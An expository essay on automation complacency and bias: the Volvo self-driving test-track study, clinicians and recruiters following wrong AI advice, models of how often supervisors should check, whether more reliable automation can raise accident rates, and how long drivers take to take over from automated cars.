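A test by engineers at Volvo suggests that making people look is not enough to stop them missing failures. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers follow another car on a test track in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds before the driver's own car would reach it.

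The researchers ran the test three times, each time doing more to prepare the driver:

| | Drivers | What they were told | Reminders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 30 | The car could drive the whole route, but they should supervise it | None | The car braked by itself. Only one driver steered before it did |
| Second | 16 | A two-page manual said that the car had limitations and that they were responsible | A warning if they looked away too long | 5 hit the bag |
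| Third | 60 | A half-hour class, with videos, explained that the car would not detect objects on the road | The same kind of warning, and for half the drivers another if they let go of the wheel | 16 hit the bag or the inflatable car |

In the first experiment, every driver looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and 11 of them for more than eight. One stared at the middle of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders stopped most of this. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for eight seconds, and the five drivers who hit the bag all had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

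In the second and third experiments combined, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. Reminding drivers to hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 who got the reminder crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not get it, and most of those nine had their hands on the wheel at the time.

The drivers said they had expected the car to deal with it. One had been about to steer around the bag, but "thought the car would steer away". Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at about 6 out of 7 on average, and the others at about 4. Many of those who crashed in the third experiment had taken a class about this danger less than two weeks earlier. Half an hour of watching the car drive faultlessly seems to have influenced them more than the class did.

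Victor and colleagues compare the situation to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. A driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car will not avoid it, and act. Reminders help only with seeing the obstacle. In the terms of the cockpit research, these drivers had a wrong model of what the system would do, even though they had recently been taught the right one.

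The paper's title describes the drivers as having "eyes on threat", which oversimplifies a little. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash, so looking away still mattered. No group drove by hand, so nobody knows how many ordinary drivers would have hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead. All the participants worked for Volvo, experimenters were sitting in the car, and some of the drivers said that hitting the bag would probably not have been dangerous. Drivers who were asked how much they trusted the car just after crashing it may also have made excuses. The 28% crash rate therefore can't be applied to public roads. There is better evidence that some people watch an obstacle approach and wait for the car to react, because the drivers described doing this and the videos are consistent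 with their accounts.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Like these drivers, doctors who use AI can see the evidence for themselves and also have a system that usually interprets it correctly. Automation bias means following such a system when it is wrong, or overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

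| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the best group was wrong more often than not. Neither the rarity of errors nor distraction can explain this, because almost a third of the later ratings were wrong and the radiologists' only task was to judge the images.

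That experiment dates from 2023, when medical AI mostly meant programs that marked images. Doctors today are more likely to ask a language model, which gives its reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, and the others averaged 85%.

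The training evidently did not make the doctors immune to the AI's errors. But the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so the doctors who got planted errors may have scored lower because the errors misled them, because they missed out on help that the others received, or both. Even a doctor who ignored the AI completely would have scored lower than one who had good advice throughout.

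In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall. The researchers counted automation bias only where wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate, and found a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

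The 7% figure seems far less alarming than the mammography figures partly because it leaves out everyone who would have been wrong anyway. Writing down an answer before seeing the advice may also protect people from being misled by it. The 7% figure is the stricter count, so it is better evidence that advice changed people's minds.

### A matter of attention?

Raja Parasuraman, who ran the flight simulations, later worked with the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey to try to explain together why people miss failures and why they follow bad advice. Their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. De Boer and Dekker set out to challenge this account with their survey of pilots.

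People with several tasks give their attention to the ones that seem to need it. A system that has worked well so far seems to need little, so they check it less. Nearly always, nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. Noticing a failure reverses the process, at least for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and simple instructions do not remove it.

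This fits the flight simulations very well, including the finding that the effect vanished when people had only the gauges to watch. The mammography results look harder to explain, because the radiologists were examining the images that should have revealed their mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey's answer is that people may look at the evidence without paying full attention to it because they have already accepted the system's conclusion.

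Victor and colleagues think instead that their drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted what the car would do. An observer cannot easily distinguish this from inattention, because in both cases the driver looks straight at a problem and does nothing. The drivers' later accounts suggest that at least some of them did predict wrongly. A driver who remembers starting to steer and then deciding to leave it to the car had certainly noticed the bag.

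### Is it a fault at all?

In 2000, the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal, when such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes this objection. It also notes that "complacency and over familiarity" came up in 75% of the accidents and near misses among track workers that British rail investigators reviewed. The label may not explain very much, because it is applied to so many cases.

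Moray and Inagaki argued that nobody can watch everything at once, so a good supervisor must look at each thing only as often as it deserves. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures. To show that someone is complacent, a researcher must therefore show that the person checked too rarely, not just that they missed a failure.

A simple model makes the point clearer. Suppose each check of a system costs an amount *c*, because it takes the supervisor away from other work. The system fails on average *f* times a minute, and every minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs an amount *k*. If the supervisor checks every *T* minutes, a failure lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before the next check:

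```
cost per minute  =  c/T  +  f × k × T/2

cheapest T       =  square root of ( 2c / (f × k) )
```

Suppose a supervisor loses 1 point for each check and 2 points for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. If the system fails once every 100 minutes, the supervisor should check every 10 minutes. If it improves and fails once every 10,000 minutes, the supervisor should check every 100 minutes. A failure of the better system then goes unnoticed for 50 minutes on average instead of 5. An experimenter who looked only at what happened after a failure would conclude that the supervisor had become ten times slower, although both checking intervals were optimal.

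The same goes for following advice. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time, so a doctor with no other information should always defer to it. That doctor will be right in 90% of all cases, but an experiment that reported only the cases where the AI was wrong would show the doctor's accuracy as 0%.

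Paying attention may have drawbacks even when a person has no other work to do. In *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine*, Chebolu, Dayan and Lloyd treat vigilance as a kind of internal action whose benefits and drawbacks a person has to weigh. On that view, a lapse in attention can be part of a sensible plan.

The original flight simulation is open to this objection. Participants had to supervise the automation, but the experimenters had also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how often participants should have checked the gauges. The best strategy for that task was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which suggests complacency. But they became more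 efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less so.

One good reply in defense of the complacency explanation comes from the same simulation. Rational checking should depend on how often the system fails. People with the less reliable constant automation had seven failures to catch in every ten minutes, while people with variable automation alternated between seven and two, an average of four and a half. The first group had more reason to check, yet caught a smaller share of the failures, as Langer's fixed first impression would predict. A defender of the rational account could reasonably answer that a system that keeps changing is worth watching more closely because its past performance is a weaker guide to its future performance, though this explanation was devised after the result was known.

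The Volvo drivers are a stronger case. The obstacle was in front of them, so they did not need to check again, and turning the wheel would have taken almost no effort. Waiting was sensible given what they believed about the car. But they had been taught the opposite in a class, and they let half an hour on an easy road outweigh it. A smooth half-hour is very weak evidence of what a car will do when it meets its first obstacle. The drivers' mistake was in what they concluded from their experience, which a model of how often to look does not cover.

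Manzey and others have also tried to meet Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated life-support system in which a computer diagnosed faults. To confirm a diagnosis, a person had to check certain readings, and the researchers counted how many of them each person looked at. People generally checked too few, though those who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked more. This is a better measure than counting missed failures, but it assumes that people should verify every diagnosis in full. Moray and Inagaki's point was that this may not be worth the time.

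Most of the people in these studies may have had good reasons to check less and also drawn bad conclusions. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to pay participants for a main task and deduct a known amount for each second that a failure went unnoticed. Participants would have to press a button to see the automated display, so that every check was recorded. The experimenter would then vary the failure rate and the penalty independently, over enough hours for participants to learn both.

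If people are behaving rationally, they should check about twice as often when the penalty for missing a failure is four times as large, and settle near the optimal interval between checks. If they are complacent, they should check less often than that after a long run without failures, and raising the penalty should do little to make them check more. Telling half of them the true failure rate at the start would also help distinguish the two explanations, because anyone who ignored a known rate after an hour without failures would be making the same mistake as the Volvo drivers. Some failures should also appear while the display is already open. A person who then does nothing has either not taken in the failure or expects the system to correct it, and asking them immediately afterwards could help show which.

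## Can a more reliable system make accidents more likely?

In the September 2026 interview that Vanguardia carried, Ann Carlson said that, ironically, partly automated cars become more dangerous in some respects as they improve, unless they are so good that they cause no problems. Simple arithmetic can explain both the claim and the exception, and show how much has to go wrong for the claim to be true.

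### When an improvement backfires

An accident of this kind happens when the system fails and the supervisor does not correct the failure in time. Let *f* be the number of failures per mile, and *m* the share of them that the supervisor misses or corrects too late. Multiplying the two gives the unrecovered failure rate, *R*:

```
R  =  f × m

If f falls by a factor k while m grows by a factor g:

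new R  =  old R × g / k
```

A car that fails a tenth as often has more unrecovered failures only if its driver becomes more than ten times as likely to miss a given failure.

That condition is hard to meet, because *m* cannot go above 1. A driver who already misses one failure in five can get at most five times worse, so a tenfold improvement to the car must reduce his unrecovered failures, even if he stops watching altogether. In general, an improvement by a factor *k* can increase *R* only if the supervisor currently misses fewer than one failure in *k*. *R* can never exceed *f*. Once supervisors miss nearly every failure, *m* can hardly rise, so any further improvement to the system lowers *R* by nearly the same proportion.

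Here is an invented example, with four successive versions of a car:

| Version | Miles per failure | Failures the driver misses | Miles per unrecovered failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% | 20,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 80% | 12,500 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |

Unrecovered failures are four times as common with version 2 as with version 1, because failures are ten times rarer but drivers are forty times as likely to miss one. The manufacturer of version 3 could truthfully advertise it as much safer than version 2, but it is still less safe than version 1. Drivers of version 4 have stopped watching entirely, yet they are five times safer than drivers of version 1, which is Carlson's exception.

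The peak in the middle depends on the first row, where drivers miss only one failure in 200. People in the monitoring experiments did far worse. Those with constant automation in the flight simulation missed about two thirds of its failures, so removing more than a third of the failures would have left fewer unrecovered, even if people had missed all the rest. Drivers of a car that errs every few miles may well be much more alert than people in a laboratory, since they have to be. But if supervisors already miss a large share of failures, only a small improvement in reliability can lead to more accidents.

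A rise in *m* doesn't have to come from inattention, either. Suppose a system has 1,000 failures a year, 990 obvious and 10 subtle. The supervisor catches all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, so he misses 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. If engineers then fix all the obvious failures, he misses 5 in 10, or 50%. His miss rate has risen a hundredfold, although he is just as attentive and the number of unrecovered failures is the same. Engineers probably do tend to fix obvious failures first, so finding that people miss a larger share of a better system's failures doesn't by itself show that they became complacent or that anyone is in more danger.

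### Would a sensible supervisor let this happen?

In the previous section's model, where each check takes some effort, a supervisor who reduces checking by the optimal amount loses only part of the benefit of a more reliable system. When the system became a hundred times more reliable, each failure went unnoticed for ten times as long, but the total time that failures went unnoticed still fell by 90%.

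But a more reliable system can make accidents more likely if attention is all or nothing. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that a driver would pay 1 cent a mile to avoid the effort of watching the road closely, that watching lets him catch every failure, and that each missed failure costs him $50. If the car fails every 1,000 miles, not watching would cost him an average of 5 cents a mile, so he watches and misses none. If it fails every 10,000 miles, not watching would cost him an average of half a cent a mile, so he stops watching and misses one failure every 10,000 miles.

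The driver estimates that he is half a cent per mile better off overall. People in the oncoming lane only lose, and if he ignores their losses, he will stop watching the road too soon.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, worked out a more general version in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for people who get advice from an AI. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a job candidate and either accepts it or spends effort to find out the truth. The recruiter investigates only if the assessment leaves him in enough doubt. He always investigates when the AI is useless and never does when it is perfect, and in both cases he is always right. Between these extremes he sometimes trusts a wrong assessment, so his accuracy plotted against the quality of the AI forms a U.

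The left side of the U is as high as the right only because the model assumes that effort guarantees a correct answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and says that with fallible recruiters the curve would look more like a J. The dip would remain. So whether better automation can backfire on sensible people depends on whether their attention fades gradually or stops abruptly, which we can't determine from theory.

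### Three different claims

People who say that better automation is more dangerous may have any of these in mind:

- It is worse than the previous version of the same system.
- It is worse than a person doing the job without automation.
- It does more harm in total, because people use it more.

The arithmetic above compares each version with the previous one. A version that does worse in that comparison can still be safer than no automation. If a person driving by hand made an equally serious error every 8,000 miles, version 3 in the table would be safer than driving by hand, and only version 2 would be less safe.

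It can also be very hard for a supervised car to be safer than one driven by hand, because people don't crash often. Guy Mangiamele, who runs the car-testing company AMCI Testing, told the reporters who interviewed Carlson that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it made a mistake. If a driver who would crash once in 500,000 miles by hand uses a car that fails every 1,000 miles, and every missed failure ends in a crash, he has to catch 499 out of 500 failures to crash no more often than he would by hand. Most mistakes by a real car would not end in a crash even if the driver did nothing, so the true requirement is looser, but it is hard to say by how much.

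Officials and manufacturers disagree about this comparison. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at a hearing on two fatal crashes that hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety, according to Fortune (2026). James Philbin, who leads autonomy at the carmaker Rivian, argues that the biggest danger is tired drivers and that these systems make driving much less tiring. If he is right, automation could lower *m* on a long journey even while raising it on a short one.

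Total harm depends on how much a system is used as well as on its accident rate. In a Bloomberg article about driverless taxis, David Zipper (2026) warned that safer trips would not necessarily mean fewer road deaths. One of his reasons, highlighted in the Off the Kuff blog post *Are robotaxis actually safer than human drivers?*, is that people might travel many more miles by car. The same could happen with supervised cars. Tesla's subscriptions grew by about two thirds in a year. If miles driven on the system grew as fast, crashes per mile would have to fall by 40% to keep the number of crashes on the system from increasing.

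But a mile driven on the system usually replaces a mile driven by hand. If the system is safer than the driver, using it more reduces harm, even if more crashes happen while it is on. The worry applies to trips that people wouldn't otherwise have made. Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner in California, told the same reporters that she has trouble seeing in the dark and that her car once stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, said that partial automation needs a fully competent driver at all times and can't make up for a disability. If a system is good enough that people with poor night vision start driving at night, those drivers will be less able to catch its mistakes.

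### More automation and worse recovery

Psychologists have tested part of the claim in many laboratory experiments. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 of these experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. A system that only highlights a problem has a low degree of automation, one that recommends an action has a higher degree, and one that carries out the action has a higher degree still.

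The team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and performance. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to be worse with more automation (−0.29), though only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a loss. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

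The drop in performance after a breakdown was steepest (−0.90) in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This result is the basis for the common advice to leave people some part in deciding. The result is fragile, because only two of the six experiments in that comparison appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

The analysis supports David Rosenthal's claim about cars that each handover goes worse as the automation takes on more. It can't show that accidents become more common, because the experimenters varied how much the automation did, not how often it failed, and a car can become more reliable without taking on any new task. The correlations also show only a direction, and we would need to know how much *m* and *f* each changed to tell whether the increase in *m* outweighs the improvement in *f*.

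Most of the participants were students, and people who run real plants might behave differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator with varying amounts of automation. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness and did not make them worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned this line of work in a response to another researcher, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect experiments on simple systems to predict what happens in complex ones.

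Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, three of the four from the 2014 analysis, pointed out in a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the automation in the nuclear simulator never failed. The crews had working automation to help them deal with a failed plant valve, so unsurprisingly, more automation did no harm. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The study had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

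The objection about the valve seems right, and it makes the study a much weaker refutation. But it doesn't show that the effect exists among professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still an open question.

A newer experiment in simulated air traffic control, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025), gave people two layers of automation, the simpler of which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. People were worse at detecting a failure of the more advanced layer when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had been relying on the highlights to decide where to look.

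### Recruiters with a good or bad AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model by varying the quality of the automation directly, which is a much closer test of Carlson's claim. He hired 181 professional recruiters, mostly in the US, to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that tested mathematical skill, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters a bonus for accuracy.

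At random, recruiters got no AI, a "bad" AI that was right 75% of the time, a "good" AI that was right 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, with feedback after each, and then 32 without feedback, which are the ones he analysed. These are his estimates after adjusting for differences between the recruiters:

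| AI | Seconds per application | Followed the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 72% |
| Bad (75% right) | 30 | 53% | 75% |
| Good (85% right) | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| Perfect | 19 | 85% | 85% |

The recruiters with the bad AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the good AI, a large and statistically solid difference. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's headline finding, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, rests on a second measure, a ten-point score that also reflects each recruiter's confidence. The recruiters with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that measure, with a *p*-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments.

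The economist Jason Collins doubts that the finding about accuracy would replicate. He notes in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that the two groups also read different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters with the good AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the bad AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did. If so, a firm could keep the good AI and change the description. Collins is more confident about the difference in time and effort.

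The study has become well known, and some retellings overstate what it shows. Collins quotes a passage from the book *Co-Intelligence* in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. They actually did slightly better. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, has since presented the study as part of its foundational research in a piece about AI agents. But the good and bad AIs were prediction programs that software engineers had written for a study he helped run in 2020, and they could only score candidates. The result is evidence about people who received that sort of advice from programs with error rates far above those of a modern driving system.

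The better AI made 40% fewer mistakes, but the recruiters' decisions did not detectably improve. This finding is more robust than the headline result. Some of the benefit was saved time, but Collins points to a larger loss. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time unsupervised, compared with 74% with a recruiter in charge.

The formula *R* = *f* × *m* has no room for this, because it assumes that a supervisor can only fail to help. A supervisor can also overrule a system that was right:

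```
total errors  =  f × m  +  (1 − f) × s

s = the chance that the supervisor spoils a correct result
```

The good AI was wrong on 15% of applications, and the recruiters using it were wrong on about 26%. Even if they missed all of its mistakes, they overruled correct advice on at least 11% of applications. The perfect AI's recruiters had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, and they were still wrong on about 15%. Their errors came from overruling correct advice rather than inattention, and experienced recruiters did this more. Greater vigilance lowers *m* but may raise *s*, and as *f* gets small, the second term starts to dominate.

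### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern across many tasks. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To combine scores from different tasks, the researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations.

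People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The shortfall came from cases where the AI was stronger, in which the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Where people were stronger, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46.

In two of the experiments, the AI alone was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

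These results count against two of the three versions of Carlson's claim, at least for this kind of work. People with an AI did better than people without one, and the benefit tended to be larger where the AI was stronger, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger AI lulls people into worse decisions. That second finding compares different experiments on different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than Dell'Acqua's random assignment. Whether people with an AI do worse than the AI alone is a separate matter. Such a shortfall is a reason to consider removing the person, and it can grow even while decisions get steadily more accurate.

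The experiments also have little in common with a long drive. In most of them, people chose between a few options with an AI that was often wrong, so they had plenty of errors to practise on. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

Most of the AI in those experiments was of an older kind that classifies or predicts. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They built a set of AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and report 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed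 the comparison, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The margins of error for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so there is no clear sign that it grew. People again gained more from an AI that was stronger than they were.

In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. People and AI can also do well if neither has to supervise the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that pooling diagnoses from several people and several AI models gave the most reliable results, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. The study used written cases. A driver whose car is heading for an obstacle doesn't have the time or the independent opinions that pooling requires.

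### The record of the airlines

Fatal accidents per airline flight fell steeply from the 1980s onwards, as computers took over more of the cockpit, so better automation does not always make supervised systems more dangerous. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), an opinion piece that calls for aviation-style regulation of driverless cars, puts deaths among commercial airline passengers at nearly zero a year. More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023. Airline deaths are this low even though air travel grew enormously over those decades, so the claim about total harm fails here as well.

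This is good evidence that a system can become very safe over decades while keeping human supervisors and automating more and more of their work, but much weaker evidence that the automation was responsible. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, and crews got better weather information and warnings of high ground. Streetsblog USA credits political leaders' decisions about what counts as safe enough, but Woods and Sarter gave the automation some of the credit.

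The total accident rate can also fall while one kind of accident becomes more common. If cockpit computers prevented twenty accidents a year and caused three, the rate would fall, but crashes like Asiana 214 would still be a new kind of accident caused by better automation. A forty-year trend also doesn't rule out a temporary peak like the one at version 2 in the table, because one model of aircraft could have been more dangerous than its predecessor for several years without changing the overall rate much.

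Airlines also have ways of keeping *m* low that car companies lack. An airliner has two pilots, who train for each type of aircraft and return regularly to a simulator for testing. At cruising altitude they usually have minutes to sort out a problem. Investigators examine every serious accident, and airlines change their procedures as a result. A driver has usually had no training in supervising a car and may have two or three seconds to respond.

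For cars, a fairer counter-example is automatic emergency braking. The IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that insurance claims fall further for cars whose crash-prevention systems get better ratings. A better system goes with fewer crashes, although buyers of the better-rated cars may also be more careful drivers. But the driver still steers and watches the traffic, and the system brakes only when a collision is imminent, so it can improve a great deal without giving the driver much reason to look away.

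A direct test of Carlson's claim would compare successive versions of a system that takes over the driving, used by similar people on similar roads. For each version, researchers would have to count the failures that drivers caught as well as the ones they missed, because a crash total gives *R* but does not separate *f* from *m*. In the meantime, researchers could run a partial test in aviation by comparing older and newer cockpits that the same airlines flew in the same years, counting only accidents in which the crew failed to catch a problem with the automation.

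## What happens when a person has to take over at short notice?

A supervisor who notices a failure can still correct it too late. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads, and an alarm sounds because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up, understand what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then bring the car back to a steady course. Researchers can time some of these steps much more easily than others:

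| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alarm, or sees that something is wrong | Nothing directly |
| Look | Turns from the book to the road | When the eyes move, and when they reach the road |
| Understand | Works out where the other cars are and what is blocking the lane | Nothing directly |
| Decide | Chooses to brake, steer or wait | Nothing directly |
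| Act | Takes the wheel and pedals, then uses them | When the hands reach the wheel, and the first braking or steering |
| Stabilise | Gets the car safely past the roadworks | How well the car is driven afterwards, which many studies leave out |

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, define takeover time as the time from an alert, or from the appearance of a danger, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. This doesn't measure whether the driver did the right thing, so someone who swerves without checking the next lane will have a shorter takeover time than someone who looks in the mirror first.

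Drivers usually put a hand on the wheel even earlier. They can do this while they are still working out what the alarm is about, and they can hold the wheel throughout without deciding to turn it. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel were holding it.

### Losing track before the alarm

Automation can weaken a person's understanding of a situation before anything goes wrong. In an experiment on the out-of-the-loop performance problem, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

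Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route compares the options and remembers why one is better. If a program chooses instead, the person watching can see the same options without comparing them, and has to start doing so when the program fails. This would explain how an attentive supervisor can be out of the loop, and why telling people to watch harder may not help much.

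The experiment measured how long people took to make navigation decisions, which is a very different task from steering around an obstacle. The experiments that Onnasch's team pooled in 2014 also only partly support its findings. But it gave designers a reason to consider intermediate levels of automation, where the person still makes some of the decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored a range of these levels in a task where the situation kept changing.

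### How long takeovers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph. They either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. There was no emergency and no time pressure. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At 70 mph, a car covers half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer on average, and their times varied more.

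Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Drivers generally take over more slowly when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues report the averages for the most common time limits in Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies. Drivers took over in 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds before the car reached its limit, 2.05 seconds when they had four, 2.69 seconds when they had six, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven.

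A takeover time partly measures how urgent the driver thinks the situation is, so a carmaker can't conclude from the figure of 1.14 seconds that drivers need only that long. An earlier review of 11 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but did it better. The review judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, though this depended on the driver and the situation.

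Several conditions made a difference when researchers compared them within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having closed eyes, compared with being alert and having no task* | 1.19 seconds longer |
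| Getting only a visual alert, compared with a sound or vibration* | 1.41 seconds longer |
| Having other traffic around, compared with an empty road* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |

The rows with an asterisk rest on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect.

The laboratory averages may be too optimistic because participants get practice. They often take over several times in an afternoon, and they know the experiment is about automated driving. The owner of a reliable car might go months before the first urgent request. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

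Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the same team, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could have been much longer than the averages they pooled. They had found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread.

Suppose, as an invented example, that takeover times average four seconds with a standard deviation of three, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half the drivers will take over within 3.2 seconds, but about one in 23 will need more than ten. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports Eriksson and Stanton's results and their advice that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average one.

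The car keeps moving all this time. If it holds its speed, it covers these distances:

| Time before the driver acts | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds, the mean in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 45 metres | 98 metres |
| 10 seconds | 167 metres | 361 metres |
| 25.7 seconds, the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers | 428 metres | 928 metres |

### When there is no alarm

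These times come mainly from announced handovers. For 486 of the 520 averages, the car asked the driver to take over. For the other 34, drivers had to respond to something they could see, such as a stationary vehicle ahead.

A silent failure adds a delay before the takeover can begin:

```
announced handover:  time needed  =  time to respond to the alert
silent failure:      time needed  =  time to notice the failure
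                                     + time to respond to it
```

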